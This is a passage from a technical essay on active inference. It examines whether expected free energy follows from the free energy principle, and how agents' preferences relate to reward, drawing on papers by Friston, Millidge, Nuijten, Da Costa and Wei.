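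The largest limitation is that the fitted model is much more flexible than the theory. $G$ is the sum of the two kinds of information and the pragmatic value, each with a weight of one. Zhang and colleagues gave each of the three its own weight and fitted the weights separately for every participant. The weight on pragmatic value would be hard to fix in any case, because doubling it has the same effect as doubling all the log preferences. But both kinds of information are measured in nats, so the theory does imply that their weights are equal. A model with that restriction would test $G$ more directly, especially in a game that sometimes offered information too late for anyone to use it.

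## Whether the scoring rule follows from the free energy principle

Experiments such as the apple game test whether people behave as if they minimise $G$. Supporters of active inference often make the stronger claim that the free energy principle requires any agent able to plan to minimise $G$. If so, curiosity and goal-seeking both follow from the fact that an organism stays in existence. Otherwise, $G$ is one scoring rule among several, and researchers should judge it by how well it predicts behaviour. Some papers leave the question aside. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024), for instance, defines $G$ and treats its derivation as outside its scope.

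### The argument from existence

Friston (2018), in *Am I Self-Conscious?*, argues for the stronger claim in four steps:

1. A system that lasts keeps returning to a limited set of states, as a person gets up, drinks coffee and goes to work each day. On average it must therefore move towards states that are probable for it, which are states of low surprise.
2. The consequences of an action come after the action, so a system can infer them only if its generative model extends into the future.
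3. A system with such a model will choose the actions with the least expected surprise, because "systems that select actions which do not minimize surprise cannot exist".
4. Expected surprise is uncertainty, so the system acts to resolve uncertainty.

Step 1 is about an average, so it can hold even if step 3, which is about every choice, does not. Suppose the burrowing animal decides each evening whether to go out, and chooses badly one night in ten. If a bad choice usually means only a missed meal, the animal can live for years and keep returning to its usual states, even though a tenth of its choices violate step 3.

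To persist, an animal must make choices that, taken together, keep it alive in its environment, but many rules could produce such choices. A fixed habit would be enough in a stable environment. So would planning several steps ahead for food without valuing information for its own sake. Friston could reply that he is describing a tendency, and that the softmax rule already allows for lapses. That answers the point about occasional mistakes, but it gives no reason to prefer one rule over another, because an animal could follow any of them imperfectly and survive.

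A separate problem with step 4 is that "uncertainty" can refer to outcomes or to hidden states. Expected surprise, averaged over an agent's honest forecast, is uncertainty about outcomes, and the rat that minimised it never left the centre of the maze. Friston's conclusion follows only if "uncertainty" means uncertainty about hidden states, which visiting the cue would reduce. He reaches it by treating expected surprise and expected free energy as the same quantity, which is the claim that needs an argument.

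Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, describe a related argument from self-consistency. An agent has prior beliefs about which action sequences it will follow. If it minimises free energy, the only consistent belief is that it will follow sequences that minimise free energy in the future. They point out that the argument works only if "free energy in the future" has a definite meaning, and that researchers have assumed without proof that it means $G$.

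### Extending F into the future

Millidge and colleagues ask what $F$ would look like if it covered observations the agent has not yet made. They want the new quantity to keep two properties of $F$. Minimising it should bring the approximate posterior closer to the true one, and it should be an upper bound on surprise, here the expected surprise of future observations. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) repeats these conditions and also concludes that $G$ fails them.

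Their candidate is the free energy of the future, or FEF. It keeps the terms of $F$, makes them depend on the action sequence and averages over predicted observations. Here it is beside $G$, with $\tilde p(o,s)$ standing for a generative model that the agent's preferences have biased:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\left[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\right]$$

$$G(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{Q(o,s\mid\pi)}\left[\ln Q(s\mid \pi) - \ln \tilde p(o,s)\right]$$

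The only difference is in the first term. FEF contains the belief the agent would hold after the observation, as $F$ does, while $G$ contains the belief it holds beforehand. Subtracting one line from the other gives

$$G(\pi) = \mathrm{FEF}(\pi) - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln Q(s\mid\pi)\right]}_{\text{epistemic value}}$$

Subtracting the expected information gain from the natural extension of $F$ gives $G$. Millidge and colleagues therefore conclude that epistemic value is in $G$ "by construction".

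The change of sign appears when we split the biased model into a likelihood and a prior, $\tilde p(o\mid s)\,Q(s\mid\pi)$:

$$\mathrm{FEF}(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \tilde p(o\mid s)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\ln Q(s\mid o,\pi) - \ln Q(s\mid\pi)\right]$$

The last term is the information gain again, now with a plus sign. It is the complexity term of $F$, which in perception stops the agent from overreacting to a single observation, but in planning discourages it from making observations that would change its mind. Millidge and colleagues describe an agent that pursues its preferences while exploring as little as possible.

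How far this holds depends on how the preferences enter the biased model, and Millidge and colleagues use more than one factorisation. If the rat's biased likelihood gives each outcome its preferred probability whatever the state, so that $\tilde p(o\mid s) = C(o)$, the information gain is a penalty. If FEF instead uses the same biased model as $G$, which is $C(o)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi)$, and inference is exact, the posterior terms cancel and FEF equals the expected surprise under the preferences, as their appendix confirms. The table gives the scores for the rat's first moves under both models.

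| First move | FEF, preferences in the likelihood | FEF, same biased model as $G$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cue | 2.83 | 2.14 | 1.45 |
| Enter an arm blind | 2.83 | 2.14 | 1.45 |
| Stay at the centre | 2.14 | 2.14 | 2.14 |

The first version makes the rat avoid the cue, and the second makes it indifferent. The claim that FEF discourages exploration is therefore too general. But the main conclusion still holds, because neither version gives the rat a reason to look at the cue.

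The table also shows how $G$ fails as a bound. The expected surprise under the rat's preferences is 2.14 for every move. FEF can equal this number or exceed it, so pushing FEF down limits the surprise. $G$ is lower by the amount of information gained, and a more informative move would reduce $G$ further without changing the 2.14. ($G$ can lie above the expected surprise if the approximate posterior is poor enough, but good inference removes that error.)

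Millidge and colleagues consider the defence that once the agent has learned what it can, epistemic value falls to zero and the gap closes. This happens in the maze after the rat has seen the cue, when the $G$ of the correct arm is 0.14, equal to the surprise of food. What the rat learned may also have improved its later outcomes. Millidge and colleagues accept this defence as a practical reason for using $G$, but note that engineers give the same reason for adding a curiosity bonus to a reward by hand.

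They also tried to derive $G$ by starting from the expected surprise and introducing the belief held before the observation, $Q(s\mid\pi)$. This gives the right expression but averages it over the wrong distribution, one in which future states and observations are independent. The derivation works only if they really are independent or if the agent's belief doesn't change after an observation. Both assumptions rule out the learning that epistemic value is supposed to measure.

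Their analysis covers discrete time and scores each time step separately. They leave open whether $F$ and $G$ are connected in continuous time, where the free energy principle began. They also suspect that the best way to explore, which means learning now to obtain more later, would emerge only from an analysis that linked the time steps and included learning.

### Another score with an equal claim

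Millidge and colleagues propose an alternative, the free energy of the expected future (FEEF). It measures how far the agent's predictions are from what it would like to happen:

$$\mathrm{FEEF}(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o,s)\right]$$

This score rewards information gain, as $G$ does. It also becomes $F$ once the observation has arrived, provided the agent does not bias its reading of the present, so the same quantity can be used for perception and planning. Millidge and colleagues suggest that one could argue from this that the free energy principle requires FEEF. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) extends the score to unknown parameters of the model and shows that the best distribution over action sequences is a softmax of the negative score.

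A disadvantage of FEEF is that, with the same biased model $C(o)\,Q(s\mid o,\pi)$, it gives a working cue in the maze the same score, 1.45, as a broken cue that points left or right at random. The terms for hidden states cancel, leaving only the divergence of predicted from preferred observations, which is the risk term of $G$ without the ambiguity term. A rat that used FEEF would therefore consult the broken cue as willingly as the working one, whereas under $G$ the broken cue was no better than staying put.

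Millidge and colleagues describe the difference as an extra exploratory term, which draws the agent towards observations it cannot predict. That might help in some environments, but in this maze it makes noise as attractive as information. The score more closely connected to $F$ therefore leads to worse choices here, which shows that a close connection to $F$ does not guarantee sensible behaviour.

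### Epistemic priors

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, take a different route. They keep $F$ as the quantity to minimise and change the generative model. They multiply it by a distribution over preferred states and by three further factors, which they call epistemic priors. In the notation used here, with $\theta$ for an unknown feature of the world such as the side the food is on, these are

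$$\tilde p(\pi) \propto e^{H[q(s\mid\pi)]}, \qquad \tilde p(s) \propto e^{-\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta\mid s)}H[q(o\mid s,\theta)]}, \qquad \tilde p(o,s) \propto e^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[q(\theta\mid o,s)\,\|\,q(\theta\mid s)]}$$

The factor $\tilde p(\pi)$ favours action sequences that keep many future states open. The factor $\tilde p(s)$ favours states in which observations are predictable, and $\tilde p(o,s)$ favours observations that would teach the agent about $\theta$. With these in place, the free energy of the enlarged model becomes

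$$F[q] = \mathbb{E}_{q(\pi)}\left[G(\pi)\right] + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln q(o,s,\pi,\theta) - \ln p(o,s,\pi,\theta)\right]}_{\text{complexity}} + \text{constant}$$

Minimising $F$ therefore also favours sequences with a low $G$, at some cost for departing from the honest model $p$.

Nuijten and colleagues tested this in a maze much like the rat's, over 200 episodes. The agent with epistemic priors always went to the cue and always reached the reward. Two agents without these priors never went to the cue and found the reward about half the time. In a harder maze, where moves could fail, the agent with epistemic priors succeeded in every episode. Standard planning with $G$ succeeded in 61% of episodes, because it scores fixed action sequences and can't account for how the agent will react to what it sees. The recovered rule therefore differs somewhat from the standard rule it was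 meant to recover, and it performed better in this maze.

The result was different in a third task, where the agent had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal while seeing only the nine squares around it. The agent succeeded in 89% of episodes both with the epistemic priors and with a planning objective that left them out. Nuijten and colleagues explain that the agent comes across the key and the door as it moves around, so it gains nothing from a separate drive to seek information.

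### The planning correction

That planning objective corrects a fault in ordinary planning as inference. Suppose a rat can reach food only by crossing a bridge that collapses half the time. If the rat assumes that it will get the food and infers what must have happened, it will infer that the bridge held. Crossing then looks safe, although the rat has no control over the bridge. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues remove this optimism by adding a term for the entropy of the agent's actions, so that a plan is not scored as if chance events will turn out well.

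Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, combine this correction with the epistemic priors, which they rewrite as entropy terms. If $u_t$ is the action at time $t$, the full objective is

$$F[q] + \underbrace{\sum_t H[q(u_t\mid s_{t-1})]}_{\text{planning correction}} + \underbrace{\sum_t \Big(2H[q(o_t\mid s_t,\theta)] - H[q(s_t\mid s_{t-1},u_t)] - H[q(o_t\mid s_t)]\Big)}_{\text{epistemic corrections}}$$

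Here $F$ is the ordinary free energy of the model with preferences.

The experiments compared versions of the objective on three grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each. In Frozen Lake, the agent crosses ice with hidden holes and can use a move to switch on sharper sensors. In RockSample, it can check from a distance whether a rock is valuable before collecting it. In Wumpus World, it uses noisy signs to locate the pits, a monster and some gold.

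| Grid world | No corrections | Planning correction only | All corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake, success | 51.9% | 54.5% | 95.9% |
| RockSample, average reward | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.01 |
| Wumpus World, success | 1.2% | 5.5% | 40.7% |

The epistemic terms improve these agents' performance. In RockSample, the agent with all the corrections retrieved 98.7% of the good rocks, while the others walked straight to the exit for a reward of 1. In Wumpus World, an agent with the planning correction but only the epistemic term for state transitions reached 24.0%, so the terms for observations account for much of the remaining gain.

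The results provide less evidence about the planning correction. The paper's abstract reports that the full method beats versions that omit either kind of correction, but the only agent without the planning correction had no corrections at all, so the epistemic terms were never tested alone. The small differences between the first two columns suggest that the planning correction does little by itself in these worlds, though it might matter more alongside the epistemic terms.

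The results also do not show that seeking information requires an epistemic term, and neither did the one-step scores in the rat's maze. The agents could make a later action depend on where they would be, but not on what they would have learned by then, so they could not plan to check a rock and collect it only if it was good. RockSample comes from work on planners that choose actions based on their beliefs to maximise expected reward. Comparing the agents with one of these planners would show what the epistemic terms add to planning without this restriction.

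### Deriving the rule or building it in

By adding priors, a modeller can make $F$ favour many different behaviours. $F$ contains the negative logarithm of the generative model, so multiplying the model by a factor proportional to $e^{-X}$ adds $X$ to $F$. If $X$ is the number of left turns in a plan, minimising $F$ produces an agent that avoids left turns, and the modeller could present this aversion as a consequence of variational inference. Epistemic priors add information-seeking to $F$ in the same way.

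Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that they constructed the priors so that $F$ would break down into $G$ and complexity, not to express intuitive beliefs about the world. A prior normally stays fixed during inference, but these priors depend on $q$, the belief that the agent is still working out. The agent therefore has to find a belief that is consistent with priors that change as that belief changes. Normalising each factor into a proper probability distribution would introduce a further term that depends on $q$, so the "constant" in their formula is constant only if the factors remain unnormalised.

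The second paper avoids appearing circular by writing the priors as explicit corrections, which makes the choice easier to see. Nuijten and colleagues write that the part specific to active inference "lives entirely" in the entropy correction the modeller selects. Without corrections, minimising $F$ gives KL control, an existing method with no epistemic drive.

This work builds the scoring rule into the agent's priors. This is useful in practice because it lets engineers plan with $G$ using general inference algorithms, in environments too large for the standard methods. It also answers the complaint that active inference needs one quantity for perception and an unrelated one for planning. But an agent with different priors could minimise $F$ perfectly and have no curiosity, so the rule follows from the free energy principle only if the principle gives a reason for these priors.

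### Steady states, paths and strange particles

Another derivation, from physics, starts with the distribution of states that a system settles into over a long time, its steady state, rather than with a quantity for the agent to minimise. It then works out which actions are probable under that distribution. Millidge and colleagues observe in a footnote that this approach obtains $G$ as a special case of another quantity, the Gibbs free energy, so one then has to justify that quantity as an objective.

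A simplified version shows both the appeal of the idea and its main weakness. Let $p$ describe how often a system takes each action $a$ and how often each state $s$ follows. Bayes' rule gives $p(a) = p(s)\,p(a\mid s)/p(s\mid a)$. Taking negative logarithms and averaging over the states that follow $a$, we get

$$-\ln p(a) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[p(s\mid a)\,\|\,p(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{p(s\mid a)}\left[-\ln p(a\mid s)\right]$$

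The first term on the right looks like risk, with the system's usual states in place of its preferred ones. The second term resembles ambiguity only under further assumptions about how closely the system's observations and actions follow the states outside it. The more common an action is, the lower its total score, which is the pattern that $G$ is supposed to explain.

However, the equation holds for any system. Suppose the burrowing animal goes out on nine nights in ten, is always full afterwards, and is always hungry when it stays in. Going out scores 0.11 and staying in scores 2.30. For an animal that stays in on nine nights in ten, the scores are reversed. Each animal usually "minimises" its score only because we calculated the score from what it does. To explain why an animal goes out, we would need to get its preferences from another source, such as its physiology, and the equation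 would then no longer be guaranteed to hold.

In *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, Friston and colleagues develop a version of the free energy principle based on paths. It assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of single states, which suits planning better because a plan is a trajectory. They classify systems, which they call particles, by how their parts influence one another. In a "strange" particle, actions don't directly influence internal states, which can register them only through their sensory effects. Similarly, a person reaching for a cup in the dark learns where their hand has gone from sensors in the arm. One can describe a strange particle as inferring its own actions as well as the state of the world.

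This gives a physical interpretation to planning as inference, which treats the action sequence as a hidden variable. It also helps explain the simulated rat's uncertainty about which path it had taken, which earlier seemed to be a by-product of the mathematics. But inferring one's actions is different from ranking them. A system could infer from its sensors that it is walking left without having compared left with right. Deriving $G$ from hidden actions still requires the probability of each path to reflect risk and ambiguity. The problem of the two burrowing animals applies to paths as much as to states.

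In *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (2022), Aguilera and colleagues raise doubts about an earlier stage of the argument. They examined simple linear systems with noise, where they could check the principle's assumptions directly. The conditions for a Markov blanket, together with restrictions on how the system circulates through its states, held only in a narrow range of cases. They also found that the step from physical dynamics to inference treats the change in a system's average state as the average of its changes. The two can differ because a system's history matters. A room at 19 °C may be warming or cooling, and the average over all its visits to 19 °C does not show which.

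In a published reply, Heins and Da Costa accept that sparse connections between a system's parts do not guarantee a Markov blanket, and work out when such connections do produce one in systems with Gaussian steady states. The path formulation avoids part of the criticism because it does not need a steady state. These replies narrow or repair the principle's claims about which systems seem to infer things about their surroundings. They do not supply the step to $G$, which would be missing even if every system had a perfect Markov blanket.

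### The charge of tautology

In the essay with the four thermostat questions, Byrnes also objects that the free energy principle is an unfalsifiable tautology. Friston agrees, so the dispute is over whether this matters. Byrnes argues that anyone may ignore a tautology, because whatever follows from it also follows from the assumptions behind it. He allows that some tautologies are still worth knowing, such as Noether's theorem, which states that every continuous symmetry in the laws of physics has a corresponding conserved quantity. For instance, angular momentum is conserved because the laws are the same in every direction. A physicist therefore knows something about how a molecule will spin in empty space without calculating the forces between its atoms.

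Byrnes sees no comparable benefit from the free energy principle, and he seems right, at least about planning. One cannot work out whether an animal will look at a cue before choosing an arm from the fact that it persists. One also needs its preferences, its model and a scoring rule, and the derivations above either leave the rule open or assume it. Noether's theorem also requires an input, the symmetry, but a physicist can check for the symmetry without first observing the conservation law. The steady-state argument lacks this independent check when an animal's preferences are inferred from its behaviour.

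*System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) treats $F$ and $G$ as separate quantities with different purposes, and repeats the caution that a well-behaved $F$ is not evidence of inference.

Leventov concedes that the free energy principle inspired active inference but does not entail it. This position is more defensible than Friston's argument from existence, and it does little to weaken active inference as an account of behaviour. It allows the theory to be right about rats but wrong about bacteria, whereas a theory that followed from mere existence would have to hold for both. It also means that a successful experiment supports only the particular model tested, not the principle behind it.

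A derivation could still change this if it fixed some feature of $G$ from assumptions that researchers could check before watching the agent choose. The equal weighting of the two kinds of information in the apple game would be a good candidate, because people's choices could contradict it.

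## Where preferences come from and how they relate to reward and desire

In the maze, swapping two preferences stopped the foraging rat from ever entering a food arm, even though the scoring rule stayed the same. To explain why real animals look for food, active inference therefore needs to account for where the preferences C come from. They could come from evolution, the agent's own history, watching an expert, or the person who builds the model.

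### Inherited preferences

*Free Energy, Value, and Attractors* distinguishes innate priors, with which natural selection endows an agent, from priors that the agent acquires through perception. Preferences about body temperature or hunger are natural candidates for the innate kind. The agent does not have to compute them, because selection has already done the work. Suppose half of a population of burrowing animals prefer to be at 37 °C and leave three surviving offspring each, while the other half prefer 40 °C and leave one. In the next generation, the share that prefers 37 °C is

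$$\frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.75$$

This has the same form as Bayes' rule, with the number of offspring in place of the likelihood. Friston, Adams and Montague (2012), in *What is value—accumulated reward or evidence?*, suggest that natural selection may act as Bayesian model selection, a method of comparing models by the probability they give to the data.

Inherited preferences spread by helping animals reproduce, but a model can gain evidence by predicting observations without helping an animal reproduce. Suppose one animal never leaves its burrow, and its model gives what it senses there a probability of 0.9 each night. Another animal forages, and its model gives its more varied sensations a probability of 0.5. After ten nights, the first animal's model has about 350 times as much evidence as the second's, but the first animal is starving. Requiring its model to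 make starvation improbable would fix the example, but only by adding the preference whose origin we wanted to explain.

Inherited preferences also reflect the surroundings of an animal's ancestors, and they cannot cover activities with no evolutionary history. Friston and colleagues point out that it would be hard to write down a reward function that explains why someone is reading their paper. It would be just as hard to find a preference for reading in an inherited C.

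### Learning to prefer what is familiar

An agent could also learn its preferences. In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference*, Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues (2023) note that learning can involve updating C as well as the model of the world. The simplest rule would be to count how often each outcome has occurred and treat the frequencies as preferences.

Suppose the burrowing animal starts with a count of one for "full" and one for "hungry", so it has no preference between them. It lives in a poor field and goes hungry on eight of its first ten nights. The counts are now 3 for "full" and 9 for "hungry", so C gives "hungry" a probability of 0.75. The animal discovers a rich meadow where it would be full nine nights in ten. If there is nothing to learn in either place, $G$ is the divergence of the predicted outcomes from C, which is 0.01 for the poor field and 0.95 for the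 meadow. The animal therefore stays in the field, where each hungry night strengthens its preference for hunger.

A strong innate preference would only delay this. If the animal started with counts of 90 for "full" and 10 for "hungry", it would still prefer to be full after ten nights in the poor field, but after a thousand nights the probability of "hungry" under C would be 0.74.

The counting rule has some basis, because an animal that has survived somewhere has evidence that it can survive there. But the rule cannot distinguish a habitat that suits the animal from one that it has merely endured. Under this rule, the animal mistakes its own habits for preferences, as we could when applying the steady-state argument to either burrowing animal.

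Da Costa and colleagues describe an approach that avoids this problem. The modeller treats reward as one of the agent's observations and gives it a fixed high preference, and the agent learns which states produce it. After each trial, the agent adds what it observed to a running count for each state, weighted by its belief that it was in that state. These counts determine the likelihood A, not the preferences C. A rat that comes to favour the left arm may therefore have a new belief about where the food is but the same preferences as before. This method fails when the agent misidentifies its state, because it then adds the counts to the wrong state.

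### Learning from an expert, or from the modeller

A learner without much experience could copy an expert. Suppose an expert rat always visits the cue and then the correct arm, so half of its outcomes are neutral and half are food. A learner that adopts these frequencies as its C has no preference between eating and standing at the cue, even though the expert visits the cue only to find the food.

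It would be better to infer the preferences that best explain the expert's choices, but different preferences can explain the same choices. Let $p$ be the expert's probability that the food is on the right, and $D$ the difference in log preference between food and an empty arm. The advantage of the right arm over the left is then $(2p-1)D$. This advantage is 1.6 both for an expert with $p = 0.7$ and $D = 4$ and for a hungrier but less confident one with $p = 0.6$ and $D = 8$. With a softmax precision of 1, both choose the right arm about five times as often as the left, so an observer who sees only their choices cannot tell them apart.

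More generally, behavior may not be enough to identify the preferences behind it. According to the complete class theorem, a statistical result that Friston and colleagues cite, every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one pair of prior beliefs and costs, but that pair may not be unique. (A rule is admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every case and better in some.) A learner can narrow down the possible pairs by watching an expert in many situations where the learner knows the expert's beliefs, but it will still copy any bad preferences the expert has.

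In most simulations, the modeller chooses C. In their 2024 paper on agency, Da Costa and colleagues present this as an advantage for engineering, because the designer can write an agent's goals into the model explicitly and use them to explain its behaviour. The designer may still write down the wrong goals. Biologists face a further problem, because a preference chosen to fit an animal's behaviour cannot also explain that behaviour.

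### Value as evidence

In reinforcement learning, a reward $R(s)$ is a number attached to a state, and the value of a state is the total reward that an agent can expect from there on if it acts as well as possible. An agent that knows the transitions can calculate values with the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = R(s) + \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,V(s')$$

Friston and colleagues argue that value explains behaviour in a circle, because optimal behaviour is what maximises value and value is what optimal behaviour maximises. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind*, a later paper on brain and behaviour, repeats the charge and adds that value functions can represent an agent's preferences without explaining their origin. Friston and colleagues propose instead that the value of an observation is its log probability under the agent's model $m$:

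$$V(o \mid m) = \ln P(o \mid m)$$

The value of an observation is the negative of its surprise, which is also the log evidence for the model. In the thermometer example, "high" has a value of −0.53 and "low" has −0.89. On this view, an agent that seeks valuable observations is gathering evidence for its model of the world.

To show that priors can replace rewards, Friston and colleagues first consider an agent with a prior belief that states will change as they would under an optimal policy. The agent acts to make its next observation fit this prior, so it follows the policy exactly. But the modeller needs the optimal policy to write down the prior, and finding that policy is the problem the Bellman equation solves. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that this scheme does not solve the control problem explicitly.

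Their second method is more impressive. A car has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first climb the opposite slope to gain momentum. The agent knows how its actions affect the car, and its prior gives a high probability to being at the parking place with zero speed at the end. It then infers the actions that would get it there. In a simulation with 16 time steps, 1,024 combinations of position and speed, and five levels of acceleration, the car backed away from its target and then reached it. The modeller chose the parking place, but a prior about that one future moment was enough to produce the detour, without a reward for any of the steps along the way.

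The charge of circularity applies to a value function inferred from behaviour, but not to one computed from independent rewards, such as the money paid for apples in an experiment. Defining value as evidence is open to the same charge, because an animal's usual states are then valuable only in the sense that it usually occupies them. Both approaches require independent information about what the animal needs.

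Friston and colleagues do try to derive one kind of prior. They assume that organisms keep the states of their surroundings within narrow limits, which requires low uncertainty about the hidden states as well as unsurprising sensations. An agent should therefore expect to sample the world in ways that reduce its uncertainty. They use this prior to simulate the eye movements of someone examining a picture. The prior could explain why an animal looks around, but not why it eats. It corresponds to the epistemic half of $G$, while the agent's preferences, C, are in the other half.

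They also claim that priors can specify behaviour that no value function can. An animal that walks in circles, for example, cannot always be moving to places of higher value, because the value would have to rise at every step yet return to its starting level after each lap. Walking and handwriting contain rotations of this kind. The argument is correct for an agent that only climbs a fixed value function, but reinforcement learning is not limited to such agents. Da Costa and colleagues note that a reward can depend on the previous state and action if the present state is defined to include them. A modeller could therefore make walking in circles optimal by rewarding every clockwise step.

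### From reward to preference

If a reward function is available, there is a standard way to turn it into preferences:

$$C_\beta(s) = \frac{e^{\beta R(s)}}{\sum_{s'} e^{\beta R(s')}}$$

The parameter $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, a term from physics. When $\beta$ is low (high temperature), the preferences are nearly flat, and as it rises they concentrate on the states with the most reward. The same formula works for rewards attached to outcomes. The table shows the results for rewards of 2 for food, 0 for a neutral outcome and −2 for an empty arm. The row with $\beta = 1$ gives the rat's original preferences. The last column gives the amount of reward that changes $G$ as much as learning the result of a fair coin toss (0.69 nats).

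| $\beta$ | C(food) | C(neutral) | C(empty) | Reward equal to a coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 2 × 10<sup>−9</sup> | 4 × 10<sup>−18</sup> | 0.07 |

Multiplying every reward by ten can change the best policy in active inference, though not in ordinary reinforcement learning, because reward then counts for ten times as much while the value of information, measured in nats, stays the same. Translating a reward function into preferences therefore requires specifying how much reward is worth one nat of information, which the original function does not do.

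The translation also loses the absolute level of reward. Adding the same amount to every reward leaves C unchanged, because the sum in the denominator cancels it. This is harmless when all plans have the same length, but it can matter when an agent decides how long to continue. Suppose each night in a warm burrow has a reward of 1 and each night in a cold one has a reward of 0. A reward-maximising animal would want as many warm nights as possible. But with $\beta = 1$, a warm night has a log preference of −0.31, because no probability can exceed one and so no log preference can be positive. An agent that added up these log preferences would end the trial at once if ending it scored zero.

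### When minimising expected free energy maximises reward

Da Costa and colleagues proved when an agent with these preferences behaves as a reward maximiser would. They assume a finite number of states, actions and time steps, and an agent that already knows the transitions and the rewards. In the simplest case, it can also see which state it is in. There is then no ambiguity, and $G$ is the divergence of the predicted sequence of states from the preferred one. Substituting $C_\beta$ gives

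$$G(\pi) = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R\right] - H\left[Q(s_{1:T} \mid \pi)\right] + \text{constant}$$

where $R$ is the total reward over the sequence and $H$ is the entropy of the predicted states. As $\beta$ grows, the reward term dominates. In the limit, the action sequence with the lowest $G$ is one that maximises expected reward. If several sequences tie, the agent chooses the one with the most varied future states, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

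A finite $\beta$ is enough to get the same result as the limit. The entropy of $T$ steps through $N$ states cannot exceed $T\ln N$, so if the best sequences lead all others by at least $\Delta$ in expected reward, any $\beta$ above $T\ln N/\Delta$ will do. With one step, four states and a lead of 0.1, this threshold is about 14. Setting C directly to its limiting form would be a mistake, because states without the maximum reward would then have a probability of zero. Any plan that might miss the maximum would have an infinite $G$, so the agent could not distinguish a 90% chance of success from a 10% chance.

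The best fixed sequence of actions may not be optimal, because an agent can often do better by waiting to see what happens before choosing its next action. Suppose a door leads at random to a red room, with food behind the left flap, or a blue room, with food behind the right flap. The food is worth 1, and a rat that stays outside can have a snack worth 0.6. "Door, then left" and "door, then right" each find food half the time, so a rat that compares fixed sequences takes the snack. A rat that realised it would see the colour before choosing a flap would go through the door and always get the food.

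Da Costa and colleagues therefore obtain different results for two versions of active inference:

- The standard version, which scores fixed action sequences, is guaranteed to choose optimal actions only when it plans one step ahead.
- "Sophisticated inference" assumes that the agent will choose the best action in whatever state it reaches next. It is optimal for any finite number of steps, because in the limit it coincides with backward induction, a method that starts with the last decision and works back to the first.

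Both results also hold for agents that cannot see their state directly, provided they infer it exactly. The published algorithm for sophisticated inference generally does not perform exact inference, so the guarantee holds only approximately in practice.

These theorems show that active inference can reproduce reward maximisation, but not that it improves on it. They rely on a limit in which curiosity influences the choice between plans only when their expected rewards are equal.

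### Information gain as a substitute for planning

An agent can value information without an epistemic term. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) compares active inference with the reward-maximising policy for an agent that is uncertain about its state. That policy already takes into account what the agent will learn. With the rewards above, a rat that plans as if it will learn nothing expects an average reward of zero from the food arms, whether or not it visits the cue first. A rat that plans to read the cue and then choose an arm expects a reward of 2 there. In decision theory, this difference is the value of the information.

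Standard active inference plans as if no observations were coming, but adds information gain to the score. Wei interprets this addition as compensation for ignoring future observations. The compensation can only be approximate, because information gain measures how much the rat learns, not how useful the knowledge is. If the rewards in the arms were ten times as large, the cue would be worth 20 instead of 2, but it would still provide 0.69 nats of information.

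Wei proves limits on how much reward each kind of agent can lose compared with the optimal policy. Let $I$ be the average information gain under that policy, $R_{\max}$ the size of the largest reward, and $\delta$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. $K$ limits how much more often the weaker agents end up in any situation than the optimal agent does. The part of the limit that depends on information is

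$$\underbrace{\frac{(K+1)\,\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\delta)^2}\,I}_{\text{without an epistemic term}} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\frac{(K+1)\,\delta R_{\max}}{(1-\delta)^2}\,I - \frac{K+1}{1-\delta}\,I}_{\text{with } G}$$

The epistemic term lowers this part by a fraction $(1-\delta)/(\delta R_{\max})$. When the largest reward is 1, the reduction is 11% for $\delta = 0.9$ and 1% for $\delta = 0.99$, so it is small for agents that look far ahead. Lowering the limit on the loss also doesn't guarantee a smaller loss.

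The proof assumes that every observation provides at least 2 nats of information, more than it takes to identify one of seven equally likely possibilities. The maze's cue provides much less. Wei considers this assumption conservative because uncertainty disappears quickly in many environments, and the methods then differ little. The proof also assumes that the preferences are strong enough for the reward gained from new information to outweigh the reduction in what is left to learn.

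If the preferences are too weak, information can distract the agent from its task. Suppose the rat knows that the food is on the left, but could watch a coin toss instead. With $\beta = 0.25$, $G$ is 0.68 for the food and 0.49 for the coin. If there were a new toss at every step, a rat that always chose the lower $G$ would never eat. With $\beta = 1$, it goes to the food. The $\beta$ needed for reward-optimal behaviour depends on how much there is to learn in the environment, so a modeller cannot set $\beta$ from the agent's needs alone.

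The epistemic term is harder to justify as an aid to collecting reward in sophisticated inference, which already plans for what the agent will learn. Adding information gain therefore counts some of the benefit twice. Wei notes that the extra term breaks the equivalence with the optimal policy, and Da Costa and colleagues recover that equivalence only by letting $\beta$ go to infinity. An agent may still want knowledge for its own sake, but that is a further preference rather than a better way to satisfy its others.

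### Wanting what one does not expect

A student can expect to fail an exam and still want to pass it. If the student passes, the belief was wrong but the desire was satisfied. Philosophers have long distinguished belief from desire in this way, and the distinction is a problem for any theory that replaces desires with predictions.

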